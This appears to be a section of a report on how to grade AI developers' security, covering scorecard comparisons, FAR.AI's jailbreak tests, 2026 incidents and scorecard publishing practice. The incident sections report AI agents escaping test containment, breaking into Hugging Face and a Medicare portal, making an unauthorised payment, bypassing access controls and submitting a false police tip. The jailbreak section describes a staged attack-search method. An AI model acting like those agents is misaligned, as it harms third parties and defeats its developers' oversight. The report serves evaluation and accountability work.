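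Audits are comparable only if they apply a common standard. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) studied seven American systems for enforcing security standards, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It concluded that a successful system needs capable leadership, clear security requirements, and ways to verify and enforce compliance. Where one of these was weak, fewer companies complied and more gaps in security remained. The December commitments add some verification, but the standards due in January are internal, so an auditor could pass one company for controls that would fail at another.

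Mitch and colleagues compare four possible arrangements for AI developers.

| Arrangement | How it checks security | Expected level of security |
|---|---|---|
| Standards that the government enforces | Audits, inspections, government penetration tests and whistleblower reports | High |
| Approval to sell to the federal government | Vulnerability scans and outside audits | Medium |
| Certification by an industry body | Vulnerability scans and outside audits | Medium to low |
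| Self-regulation with some government help | No common checks | Low |

The stricter arrangements would cost companies more and, the researchers acknowledge, could slow innovation. Even industry certification would help a grader, though, because a public register would list the companies that had passed without revealing how they defend their weights. The register would need to include the standard and the date of each audit, since a company can lose control of its weights a week after passing.

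## Checking scores against other scorecards, tests and incidents

Graders can follow a rubric perfectly and still measure something that has little to do with security, so a finished scorecard needs checking against outside evidence. The easiest comparison is with another scorecard. Tests of the companies' models and records of real incidents are more direct evidence of security, but they are harder to interpret.

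### Jones against Wang and colleagues

Jones graded companies' reporting channels in February 2024, and Wang and colleagues graded the companies that signed the White House commitments, using evidence up to the end of that year. Fifteen companies appear in both scorecards. In the table below, tied companies each get the average of the ranks they span.

| Company | Jones, out of 20 | Wang and colleagues | Rank in Jones | Rank in Wang and colleagues |
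|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 20 | 76.7% | 1.5 | 3 |
| NVIDIA | 20 | 50.0% | 1.5 | 8.5 |
| Microsoft | 18 | 73.3% | 3 | 4 |
| Inflection | 16 | 36.7% | 4 | 13 |
| Meta | 14 | 66.7% | 5 | 5.5 |
| Anthropic | 13 | 80.0% | 6 | 2 |
| Cohere | 12 | 43.3% | 7.5 | 10 |
| OpenAI | 12 | 83.3% | 7.5 | 1 |
| Salesforce | 9 | 50.0% | 9 | 8.5 |
| Adobe | 6 | 36.7% | 10.5 | 13 |
| Amazon | 6 | 66.7% | 10.5 | 5.5 |
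| IBM | 5 | 53.3% | 12.5 | 7 |
| Palantir | 5 | 36.7% | 12.5 | 13 |
| Scale AI | 4 | 36.7% | 14 | 13 |
| Stability AI | 1 | 36.7% | 15 | 13 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings match. It is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The squared differences between the ranks add up to 265, so the usual formula gives 1 − (6 × 265) / (15 × 224), or 0.53. Correcting for tied ranks lowers it to 0.52.

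Adobe's score of 36.7% is probably wrong. If it were 50%, the scores would add up to the 256 passes that the stated mean requires and match the paper's averages for the September signatories and for companies outside the Frontier Model Forum. The correlation would then be 0.49, which is not an important change. With so few companies, a measured correlation of about 0.5 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from roughly 0 to 0.8.

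The agreement is modest partly because Wang and colleagues covered far more than reporting. Only two of their 30 indicators concern it, so OpenAI could come first with 83.3% even though Jones gave it only 12 out of 20. But comparing Jones's marks with those two indicators alone gives a correlation of 0.49, no better than before, because both indicators test for bounties.

Splitting the companies by when they signed the commitments is more revealing.

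| Companies | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| All 15 | 0.52 |
| 7 that signed in July 2023 | −0.13 |
| 8 that signed in September 2023 | 0.53 |

The July signatories tend to rank above the September ones on both scorecards, which accounts for part of the scorecards' overall agreement. Within the July group, which includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, the two rankings are essentially unrelated, so a buyer choosing between those four could not use one scorecard to predict the other.

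Broad safety scorecards agree much more closely. AI Lab Watch's July 2025 scores and the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 grades rank the six developers they share in the same order, except that OpenAI and Google DeepMind swap places, giving a rank correlation of 0.94. This is somewhat reassuring, but both relied heavily on what companies publish, so a company that writes impressive policies and ignores them could do well on both. Agreement is stronger evidence when scorecards draw on different sources, such as when one grader reads policies and another submits vulnerability reports.

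### FAR.AI's tests of four models

A test can contradict a company's published policies, because the tester attacks the model instead of reading about it. FAR.AI's leaderboard tests models with jailbreaks. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested four flagship models in July 2026 with the same 1,500 attacks, built by combining widely available techniques. They generated 1,000 of the combinations at random, and one experienced tester designed the other 500.

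The attacks had to get help with harmful requests in five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so the team tested in three rounds. They first tried each attack on eight requests in each area. If it worked on at least half of them, they tried it on 24 new ones, and if it worked on half of those, they tried it on the full set of 72. An attack that succeeded on at least 75% of the full set in any area counted as a universal jailbreak.

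| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |

The costs assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a real attacker would spend. They also assume an unskilled attacker. Expert attacks succeeded far more often than random ones, working as universal jailbreaks 77% of the time on Grok 4.5 and 46% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Random attempts produced no jailbreak for the top two models, so $14,000 is a statistical lower limit. Finding none in 1,000 attempts is still consistent with about 3 in 1,000 working.

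A zero is also less certain in some areas than in others. An automated evaluator classified each answer as harmful or not. FAR.AI's staff checked it by labelling 600 answers themselves, and found that it had missed 33% of the real jailbreaks in biology but only 11.4% in cyber. If the misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would appear to work on only 67%, below the 75% mark. The misses probably cluster among borderline answers, which would make the problem smaller. The team argues that the errors don't affect the comparison between models, and a gap of 385 to 0 is too large for them to explain.

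The tests left out the often more powerful attacks that adapt to a model's replies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks, even though the model resisted all 1,500 attacks in these tests. FAR.AI says clearly that a developer shouldn't advertise its result as proof of safety.

### A minimum standard for safeguards

FAR.AI published its Minimal Standard for Safeguards with the results. A model meets the standard if no known or easily discovered version of the listed jailbreaks can reliably get usable help from it in the tested areas. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 failed. Every defence needed to pass is publicly described and already used by more than one frontier developer, so a developer whose model fails can't plausibly claim that the standard is impossible to meet.

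This is a good candidate for a minimum requirement in a scorecard. Failing is strong evidence of weak safeguards, but passing shows only that the attacks that take the least effort don't work. The standard would have to become stricter as attacks improve, so a scorecard should record which version it used.

A grader who uses FAR.AI's results should disclose FAR.AI's interests, since it wrote the standard, ran the tests, and also tests unreleased models for many frontier developers. It also gave frontier companies the full report before publication so that they could correct factual errors. These facts are not reasons to reject the findings, but a second tester would make them more convincing.

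Two other tests give similar results. F5 (2026), a security company, ranked Claude Fable 5 first for security and Grok 4.5 last in its August 2026 update. The Future of Life Institute's year-end comparison (2025) shows the same four developers in much the same order. It uses results from Stanford's HELM Safety benchmark, which averages five tests, including HarmBench, a measure of whether models refuse harmful requests.

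| Developer and model | HarmBench | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Meta, Llama 4 Maverick | 0.66 | 0.91 |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek, R1 | 0.47 | 0.87 |
| xAI, Grok 4 | 0.40 | 0.84 |

Grok 4 trailed GPT-5 by 58 points on HarmBench but by only 14 on the five-test average, because nearly every model did well on the other four tests, one of which measures social bias. The HarmBench score is therefore more useful than the average for a grader assessing resistance to misuse.

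These HarmBench scores also fit the institute's July 2026 grades well, with a rank correlation of 0.83 across the six developers. This doesn't count as independent confirmation, because the institute used HarmBench as an indicator in its 2025 index.

### Do better reporting processes go with stronger models?

FAR.AI's results can be set beside what graders found about the same developers' processes.

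| Developer | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak | Route for jailbreak reports, August 2026 | Risk assessment grade, July 2026 | Jones's mark, February 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Over $14,000 | Yes | C+ | 13 |
| OpenAI | Over $14,000 | Yes | C+ | 12 |
| Google | $278 | Feedback button only | C+ | 20 (Google DeepMind 18) |
| SpaceXAI | $58 | Email address; one serious report got only an automated reply | D- | Not graded |

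The two models that resisted jailbreaking came from the two developers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. With only four developers, this match would happen by luck one time in six, so it is weak support for process grades. The other columns match the test results less well. The institute gave Google the same grade as Anthropic and OpenAI, although Google's model was at least 50 times cheaper to break, and Jones's older marks tended to be higher for developers whose models did worse.

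Even a perfect match wouldn't show that reporting channels make models safer. Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered safeguards, which Anthropic introduced in May 2025 and OpenAI in July. A company that spends heavily on safeguards may also pay people to read reports, so a large budget could explain both its test results and its reporting channel. Or a company may invite reports only once it expects few embarrassing ones. The evidence in two of the columns is also connected, since Gleave co-wrote the article on reporting routes and took part in the FAR.AI tests.

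Adding earlier models from the same companies doesn't help much. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also had no universal jailbreaks in these tests, but the same two developers built them under much the same policies. If the true correlation between process and robustness were 0.5, a study would need about 29 developers for an 80% chance of detecting it, which is more than the number of companies building frontier models.

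Following a developer over time would be more practical. If Google opened a jailbreak channel, a tester could compare its models before and after, using developers that changed nothing as a control. The results would still be noisy. Expert attacks found ten universal jailbreaks in biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but the newer model did no better in the other four areas. The random search also found more universal jailbreaks overall on Grok 4.5 than on Grok 4.3.

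Test results also go out of date quickly, and all four developers have released newer models since July. In a later edition of F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, Grok 4.7 ranks third, above several Claude and GPT models, although Grok 4.5 had started at the bottom. A scorecard that still failed xAI's safeguards based on the July test could be badly unfair to the current product. Each test result should include the model's full version name and the date.

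FAR.AI plans to keep adding models to the leaderboard. In November, *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reported a separate test of a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. The model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests, but with up to 99.4% when the testers used one simple technique, so a grader can't rely on a model's refusals of plain requests. The result doesn't belong in the table as a fifth row because the test used a different method and has no comparable cost figure.

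### What went wrong in 2026

The main published incidents of 2026 are a limited check on grades, even though grades are supposed to help readers avoid incidents. In these cases, developers' own agents did unauthorised things during training, testing or internal use. The cases are evidence of how well a company contains and monitors its models and how fast it warns the people affected, but they reveal little about how it treats an outsider who reports a flaw.

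In July, OpenAI disclosed that models under test had reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026) describes how the company then found more affected organisations than it had first reported. Fortune (2026) reported in September that outside researchers had found still more affected sites. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said after one such discovery that no clear standard existed for reporting this kind of misbehaviour and that it was working on one.

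*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI published six more cases on 16 September and announced a new internal process for reporting safety issues. A month later, its disclosure page listed 19 cases. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most had happened in May or June, but OpenAI had not discovered or disclosed them until months later. In one case from 26 June, a model made an unauthorised payment from somebody else's cryptocurrency wallet, and OpenAI found out in September. In another, which OpenAI rated critical, a model bypassed a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data.

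The best-documented delay concerns Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and messages tabled in the Australian parliament.

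| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

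OpenAI is responsible for the first 83 days. It took up to 54 days to find the breach, which is slow but partly excusable because its review covered billions of training and test runs. The next 29 days are much harder to excuse, because OpenAI knew about the breach and the agency could have been fixing the flaw. A notification limit of 72 hours, or even 15 days, would have expired long before the email. The Australian government caused the last nine days of delay. *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026) reports the prime minister's complaint that OpenAI had taken too long.

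Anthropic disclosed similar problems in July. Several of its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) traces this to a misunderstanding with a testing partner that left the test environment connected to the internet.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, added less serious cases. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and got round restrictions to reach data or web pages. Some of the websites belonged to American federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified every agency and briefed the White House, but didn't name the organisations, partly at their request. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits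 a false tip* (2026) covers one July case in which Claude sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable.

### Why a count of incidents misleads

Anthropic and OpenAI have the two highest grades in the Future of Life Institute's July index, and they also have long public records of misbehaving agents. A grader who deducted points for each incident might conclude that the index had the order upside down. The trouble is that the number of published incidents depends on two things besides how many there were:

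published incidents = actual incidents × share the company detects × share it publishes

Suppose company D has 40 incidents in a year, detects 80% of them and publishes every one it detects. Company E has 100 incidents, detects 20% and publishes a quarter of the ones it detects. E had two and a half times as many incidents as D, but it published 5 and D published 32, so E looks more than six times safer by public count.

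Real lists show the same distortion. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 incidents from public sources, 21 from the system cards Anthropic publishes with each model and three from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic had written up more cases in enough detail for METR to use, so the counts don't show that its agents misbehave seven times as often. A list made now could include the 19 cases on OpenAI's disclosure page and would look very different, even though the agents' behavior in the spring had not changed.

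The number of incidents a company reports also depends on how hard it looks. Anthropic later searched 481 million transcripts for models that had reached the open internet, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts*. A developer that has never searched its logs has no such findings to publish. Dividing incidents by transcripts wouldn't make companies comparable, because a better detector finds more in the same logs, and a cyberattack exercise is far more likely to go wrong than an ordinary conversation.

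Tallies taken from public incident databases can be wrong. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor that collects news reports of AI incidents. Its July entry, *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), covers the breaches at Hugging Face and at Modal, another company. A September entry, *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026), covers the takeover of a German programming site and mentions the Hugging Face attack again. The entries name three different victims, but a grader who counted entries would get two incidents, and one who added up the victims named in each entry would get four, because Hugging Face appears in both. The monitor's descriptions are AI-generated, so a grader should trace each entry to a first-hand account before using it.

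### Scoring how a company handled an incident

It is fairer to grade a company on what it did about each serious incident than on how many incidents it publishes. The criteria below use the 72-hour limit for notification. The 30-day figure for detection is a judgement call.

| Step | What earns the point | OpenAI and the Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The company finds the incident itself within 30 days | Found it itself, in up to 54 days |
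| Notification | It tells the affected organisation within 72 hours of finding it | Took at least 29 days |
| Delivery | It reaches someone who can act, and follows up if nobody replies | Emailed a public inbox; staff saw the message almost 36 hours later |
| Explanation | It describes the cause, what the model reached and what remains unknown | Described the flaw and what the model read, and offered evidence |
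| Repair | It names the changes it made and shows that they work | Cut off live internet access during training and testing, among other changes |

On this evidence, OpenAI earns the point for explanation but not the points for detection and notification. The point for delivery is debatable. OpenAI properly used the agency's official inbox for security tips, but a company whose agent has broken into a government system could reasonably be expected to telephone as well. OpenAI earns the point for repair only once there is evidence that its changes work.

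Anthropic's publications give good examples of the last two steps. For the earlier, more serious incidents, Anthropic released a transcript of one model's actions so that others could check its analysis. It also published an unfavorable finding, that Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions after researchers edited the transcript to make it clearer that the exercise was real. For repair, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that monitors for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly getting internet access. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. A scorer can check a change this specific, for instance by asking for the results of a staged escape.

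A company also needs to keep the records required to explain an incident. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) separates what belongs in an incident report from what a developer should keep and give investigators on request, and stresses the agent's tool use and written reasoning. OpenAI could find out in August what an agent had done in June only because it still had the logs. A scorecard could reasonably give companies credit for stating how long they keep such records.

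Companies could game a score for incident handling by publishing dozens of trivial incidents that they dealt with quickly. To prevent this, the grader should set a severity threshold and score only the incidents above it. The grader should not rely only on the companies' own severity labels, since Anthropic itself judged the impact of its October cases minimal and OpenAI decides which of its own cases are critical. If outsiders discover an incident first, the company should lose the point for detection but could still earn the others.

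Companies with no published incidents should get neither full marks nor zero for incident handling. The grader can leave that score blank and use a separate indicator for whether the company has searched its logs for incidents and published the period covered, the number of transcripts, the method and the result. A company that searched thoroughly and reported finding nothing would still earn the point for that indicator.

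## Publishing, correcting and updating a scorecard

Readers can't check the totals in a scorecard that publishes nothing else. They can find the mistakes in Wang and colleagues' averages only because the researchers published all 480 scores, with a reason for each. The researchers also released their search scripts and compiled sources, so anyone who dislikes a criterion can apply a different one to the same evidence.

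### What to publish

| What to publish | What readers can do with it |
|---|---|
| The full criteria, with examples of evidence that failed | Score a company themselves |
| A quotation, link, saved copy and date for every cell, and a list of places searched for every zero | Check that the evidence supports the score |
| The scoring weights and formula | Recalculate the totals |
| The evidence cut-off | See which later events the scores leave out |
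| The marks before and after companies replied | See how much the replies changed |
| The funders, and the graders' ties to graded companies | Judge who had a reason to be kind or harsh |
| A dated log of corrections | Find out whether an old copy is still right |

A scorecard's publisher can easily disclose its funding. Ranking Digital Rights, a research project that grades technology and telecoms companies on privacy and freedom of expression, named four funders in its *2018 Corporate Accountability Index*, including the US State Department. The index grades what companies reveal about sharing data with governments, so some readers will want to know that a government helped to pay for it.

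Personal ties are harder to avoid, because the people who understand AI security often work for AI companies or advise them. The Future of Life Institute says it chose its reviewers partly because they had no conflicts of interest. In the 2025 transparency index, Wan and colleagues disclose that one of them took a job at Google, which the index grades. They add that the scores were final by then and that a colleague independently reviewed that person's work.

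That is a good disclosure, but a stricter rule would require graders to declare any pay from, shares in or job discussions with a graded company over the past two years, and to let someone else grade that company. The two-year period is a judgement call.

### Letting companies reply

Graders make mistakes, and the company is often best placed to spot them. Before publishing *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), the researchers sent ten companies their scores. All ten responded, and eight contested an average of 8.75 scores each, for an average net gain of 1.25 points. The replies were more useful for exposing unclear definitions, which the researchers then tightened, than for correcting scores.

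Companies had two weeks to reply in 2023, but *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) describes several weeks of emails and video meetings. In 2025, replying raised scores by 9.71 points on average, and by 19 for AI21 Labs. In 2023 companies could cite only information that was already public by a fixed date, but later editions encouraged them to disclose more. Encouraging disclosure is good for transparency, but it makes the score depend partly on how much staff time a company can spare.

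Suppose two firms each meet 50 of 100 indicators, and the scorers overlook ten of those 50 for each firm. If one firm has a policy team that finds eight of its missing ten, it finishes with 48 points and its rival with 40, although their practices are equally good. Six of the 13 companies in the 2025 index, including the three lowest scorers, didn't submit their own report. Anthropic was also among the six but finished in the middle, so a missing report doesn't guarantee a low score.

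A grader can reduce the advantage of companies that reply by assigning a colleague to argue for each company that doesn't. The colleague should get as much time as the companies do. Replies should cite only evidence from before the cut-off, and the grader can record new disclosures separately for the next edition.

Companies also have little reason to report mistakes in their favour. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, graded messaging apps in its 2014 *Secure Messaging Scorecard* and published a log of corrections. Five of the six changes in the log added a tick, and one removed a tick. Inviting outside researchers to challenge scores during the same period would help to balance the corrections.

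Companies should be able to respond to a scorecard but not to opt out of it. *On the Difficulties of Incentivizing Online Privacy through Transparency* (2018) reports that nine German health insurers complained after researchers ranked their websites on privacy, and eight of them asked to be left out of future scans. Three said they were investigating whether the scan was an illegal attack, while others raised competition law and copyright. Most of the complaints came from insurers with poor ranks (the median was 87th of 125), so agreeing to the requests would have removed mainly weak performers. Graders who plan to scan systems or send test reports should get legal advice first.

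### When scores go out of date

The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index used evidence up to 3 June. Claude Fable 5 was released, suspended and given a new safeguard later that month. The index's introduction mentions the suspension, but the reviewers had received their evidence before any of this happened.

Policies change less dramatically but often. Piao and colleagues counted policy changes at a group of AI vendors and found that each vendor made about one every 21 months, on average. Every cell should therefore show the date it was last checked, and the whole scorecard should have an expiry date. Otherwise an abandoned scorecard, such as AI Lab Watch, which has been abandoned since September 2025, can look current for years. EFF eventually added a notice to its archived scorecard to tell people not to use it, because many of the apps had changed, "some for the better, some for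 the worse".

Scores from different editions are hard to compare because graders tend to improve the rules as they go. The average score in the transparency index fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Between those editions, Wan and colleagues rewrote the indicators and added new companies, and some companies stopped submitting reports, so we can't tell from the 17-point fall how much companies themselves changed. Wan and colleagues' conclusion that transparency has declined may well be right, but facts about individual companies are better evidence. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

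Scores from different years may not be comparable even if the indicators stay the same. The Foundation Model Transparency Index used the same 100 indicators in 2023 and 2024, but its average score rose from 37 to 58, largely because in 2024 companies could publish new information in reports written for the index.

A small change to a rubric can change a grade. The Future of Life Institute kept 35 indicators for its July index and added two, on safety incidents and military use, to the domain on current harms. OpenAI's overall grade fell from C+ to C, missing a C+ by 0.02 points. Since each domain counts for a sixth of the total, a drop of 0.12 points in that domain would account for the shortfall. The published grades don't show whether OpenAI got worse or the new indicators lowered its score. RiskRubric created the same problem when it changed its categories in 2026.

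### Re-scoring an old edition

The remedy is to apply the new rules to the old evidence. Suppose a 2025 scorecard has ten equally weighted indicators, and for 2026 the grader drops two and adds four, for a total of twelve. The grader uses evidence saved in 2025 to score the four new indicators for that year. Two fictional companies pass the following numbers of indicators.

| Indicators | Firm M, 2025 | Firm M, 2026 | Firm N, 2025 | Firm N, 2026 |
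|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dropped | 2 | Not scored | 1 | Not scored |
| 8 kept | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 added | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The grader can then calculate three scores for each firm.

| Edition and rules | Firm M | Firm N |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, old rules | 7 of 10 = 70% | 5 of 10 = 50% |
| 2025, new rules | 5 of 12 = 42% | 7 of 12 = 58% |
| 2026, new rules | 6 of 12 = 50% | 7 of 12 = 58% |

M adopted a new practice between the two editions, and N changed nothing. M's score still fell by 20 points, because the new rules lowered it by 28 and the new practice raised it by eight. N's score rose only because the rules changed, and N would already have been ahead in 2025 under the new rules. Someone who compared only the two published editions would wrongly conclude that N had improved and taken first place from M as a result.

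This works only if the grader saved enough evidence. If nobody kept M's old policies, M could have met anywhere from none to all four of the new indicators in 2025. Its re-scored result would then be between 42% and 75%, and nobody could tell whether it had improved. The grader could fairly compare the firms on the eight indicators that both editions share, but here that would show no change and miss M's new practice. Graders should therefore save whole policies, including the parts that no current criterion uses. A change in scoring weights is easier to handle, since the grader can recalculate the old total from the old scores.

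### What publication does to companies

Graders usually hope that companies will improve to get a better score. Kogen's *From Statistics to Stories* (2024) offers some evidence from an evaluation of the Ranking Digital Rights index in 2018. Kogen read the project's internal documents and interviewed representatives of 14 civil society groups and 12 companies, 11 of which were in the index.

Fifteen of the 22 ranked companies had discussed their preliminary results with the graders. Eight of the 12 company interviewees said they had changed their public disclosures to match what the index recommended, which would mean that at least seven of the 22 companies (32%) had done so. The project's director told DW Akademie that 17 of the 22 had made changes between 2017 and 2018, many in direct response to the previous evaluation.

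The index seems likely to have had some effect, but both figures probably overstate it. Companies that agree to an interview are probably the ones that care most about their scores, and the director had an obvious interest in the result. The interviewees also said they had changed their companies' disclosures, which are what the index grades, but the study doesn't show whether anyone's data became safer.

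Kogen was mainly interested in whether campaigners could use the index, and found three ways it could help them. Journalists see numbers from a transparent method as more legitimate than a campaigner's word, evidence against a named company is newsworthy, and groups with different causes can each pick out the figures they need. Seven of the groups knew the index and thought it highly relevant, but had made only superficial use of its data. The index had more than 10,000 data points, and many groups wanted the project to write the stories for them.

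Kogen thinks training would work better, because campaigners know best which story they need and when. In a summary for the project's website, *Using Data to Support Social Movements* (2022), Kogen points out that analysis can be as simple as comparing companies on one indicator. A security scorecard could make such comparisons easy by giving each practice, such as accepting jailbreak reports, its own page.

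### The Secure Messaging Scorecard

EFF's scorecard shows how publication can go wrong even when the grader means well and many people pay attention. It gave each messaging app a tick or a cross on seven criteria:

- it encrypts messages in transit
- the provider has no key that would let it read them (end-to-end encryption)
- users can verify who they are talking to
- past messages stay secure if somebody steals a user's keys
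- the source code is open to review
- the design of the encryption is well documented
- an independent team has audited the app in the past 12 months

The scorecard pushed some developers to act. In *The fight over EFF's Secure Messaging Scorecard*, an EFF director told O'Neill that a well-known technology company had pulled a team off another project to audit its app, then found and fixed many problems. He didn't name the company, so nobody else could verify his account.

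Critics objected from the start that the ticks misled people. EFF's scorecard launched with a tick for Skype's end-to-end encryption despite leaked documents about American surveillance of its calls, and EFF removed the tick within days. Cryptocat got a perfect score despite a history of broken security. EFF replied that audits had found those flaws and the developers had fixed them. That is a fair defence of Cryptocat, but the audit criterion was still weak because a tick showed only that an audit had taken place. Pidgin got the audit tick even though its developers told EFF they didn't know how thorough their audits had been.

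Jones and Hodson (2016), in *A review of the EFF secure messaging scorecard*, tested the ticks more directly. They picked RetroShare, which had passed everything except the audit criterion, and limited their code review to 24 hours of work. They found several remotely exploitable flaws. They also asked EFF to link each cell to its supporting evidence. Musiani and Ermoshina (2017), in *What is a Good Secure Messaging Tool?*, learned from interviews with EFF staff that some ticks were based on private emails with developers, so EFF would have struggled to provide such links for every cell.

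Counting ticks was misleading because apps with very different protections could get the same total. An app could meet the fourth criterion only if it met the second, so one whose provider could read every message failed both but could still get five out of seven. An app with end-to-end encryption but no open code or audit would also get five. Some developers advertised their totals. The staff told Musiani and Ermoshina that they had meant the grid largely as a checklist for developers, but that users were choosing apps with it, including people in Syria and Egypt whose safety depended on their messages. A separate study found that users misunderstood four of the criteria and thought the other three, which included open code, made an app less secure.

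EFF withdrew the scorecard in August 2016 and later explained that the format had "dangerously oversimplified" the question. It first planned to replace the scorecard with a guide that would sort apps into tiers, count only public evidence and leave the top tier empty. After several drafts, EFF concluded that it couldn't describe many popular apps' security features clearly and completely for readers with such varied needs, so it published a series of articles on the complexities of secure messaging instead.

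A minimum requirement for end-to-end encryption would have stopped the five-tick apps from looking equal, and a link in every cell would have let readers spot the weak audits. The confusion among users is harder to fix. Before publishing, a grader should show a draft to a dozen intended readers and ask what they would do because of it.

### A policy and an inbox nobody reads

A company can also raise its score without improving its practices. Suppose a company copies a competitor's excellent disclosure policy, with safe harbour, a severity scale and deadlines for replying, and adds an email address that nobody checks. Graders who looked only at documents would pass it on ten of the 16 indicators in the model list that apply to a company using its own models. They would pass a rival on only three if it had published just a short notice inviting reports of any flaw, even if it answered every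 report.

| Rule | Copied policy, unread inbox | Short notice, every report answered |
|---|---|---|
| Score documents only | 10 of 16 | 3 of 16 |
| Count reporting channels and deadlines only if a person answers in time | 5 of 16 | 4 of 16 |
| Also rank companies that never answer below those that do | Second | First |

Under the second rule, which relies on test reports, the company with the unread inbox loses three points for accepting reports and two for promising deadlines, and its rival gains one for telling reporters the outcome. The first company still leads because its safe harbour, severity scale and other text count. Only the minimum requirement ranks the two sensibly.

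A company that expects a test could staff the inbox for a month and then abandon it. The grader should publish the criteria but keep the test dates and sending accounts secret, and should also ask researchers how the company treated them. Requiring figures on reports received and vulnerabilities fixed makes faking harder still, especially if an auditor can check them against the inbox. Fooling all these checks would take much of the work of running a real reporting process.

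A copied policy can still be worth having, because it gives researchers something to hold the company to. This is largely true of safe harbour, since a researcher who receives a legal threat can point to the promise, whoever first wrote it. A broken deadline is also easier to criticise in public than a vague intention. The Dutch municipalities with disclosure policies fixed more of the reported flaws than those without, although more careful municipalities may simply have been more likely to write a policy.

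A security inbox that nobody reads can be worse than no inbox. A researcher who finds no address may go to a coordination centre such as CERT/CC, while one who finds a polished policy may send the details to the company and wait 90 days for an answer, with users exposed the whole time. A grader can reasonably give credit for a copied safe harbour on the day the company posts it, but should give credit for the inbox and the deadlines only after somebody has written in and got an answer.
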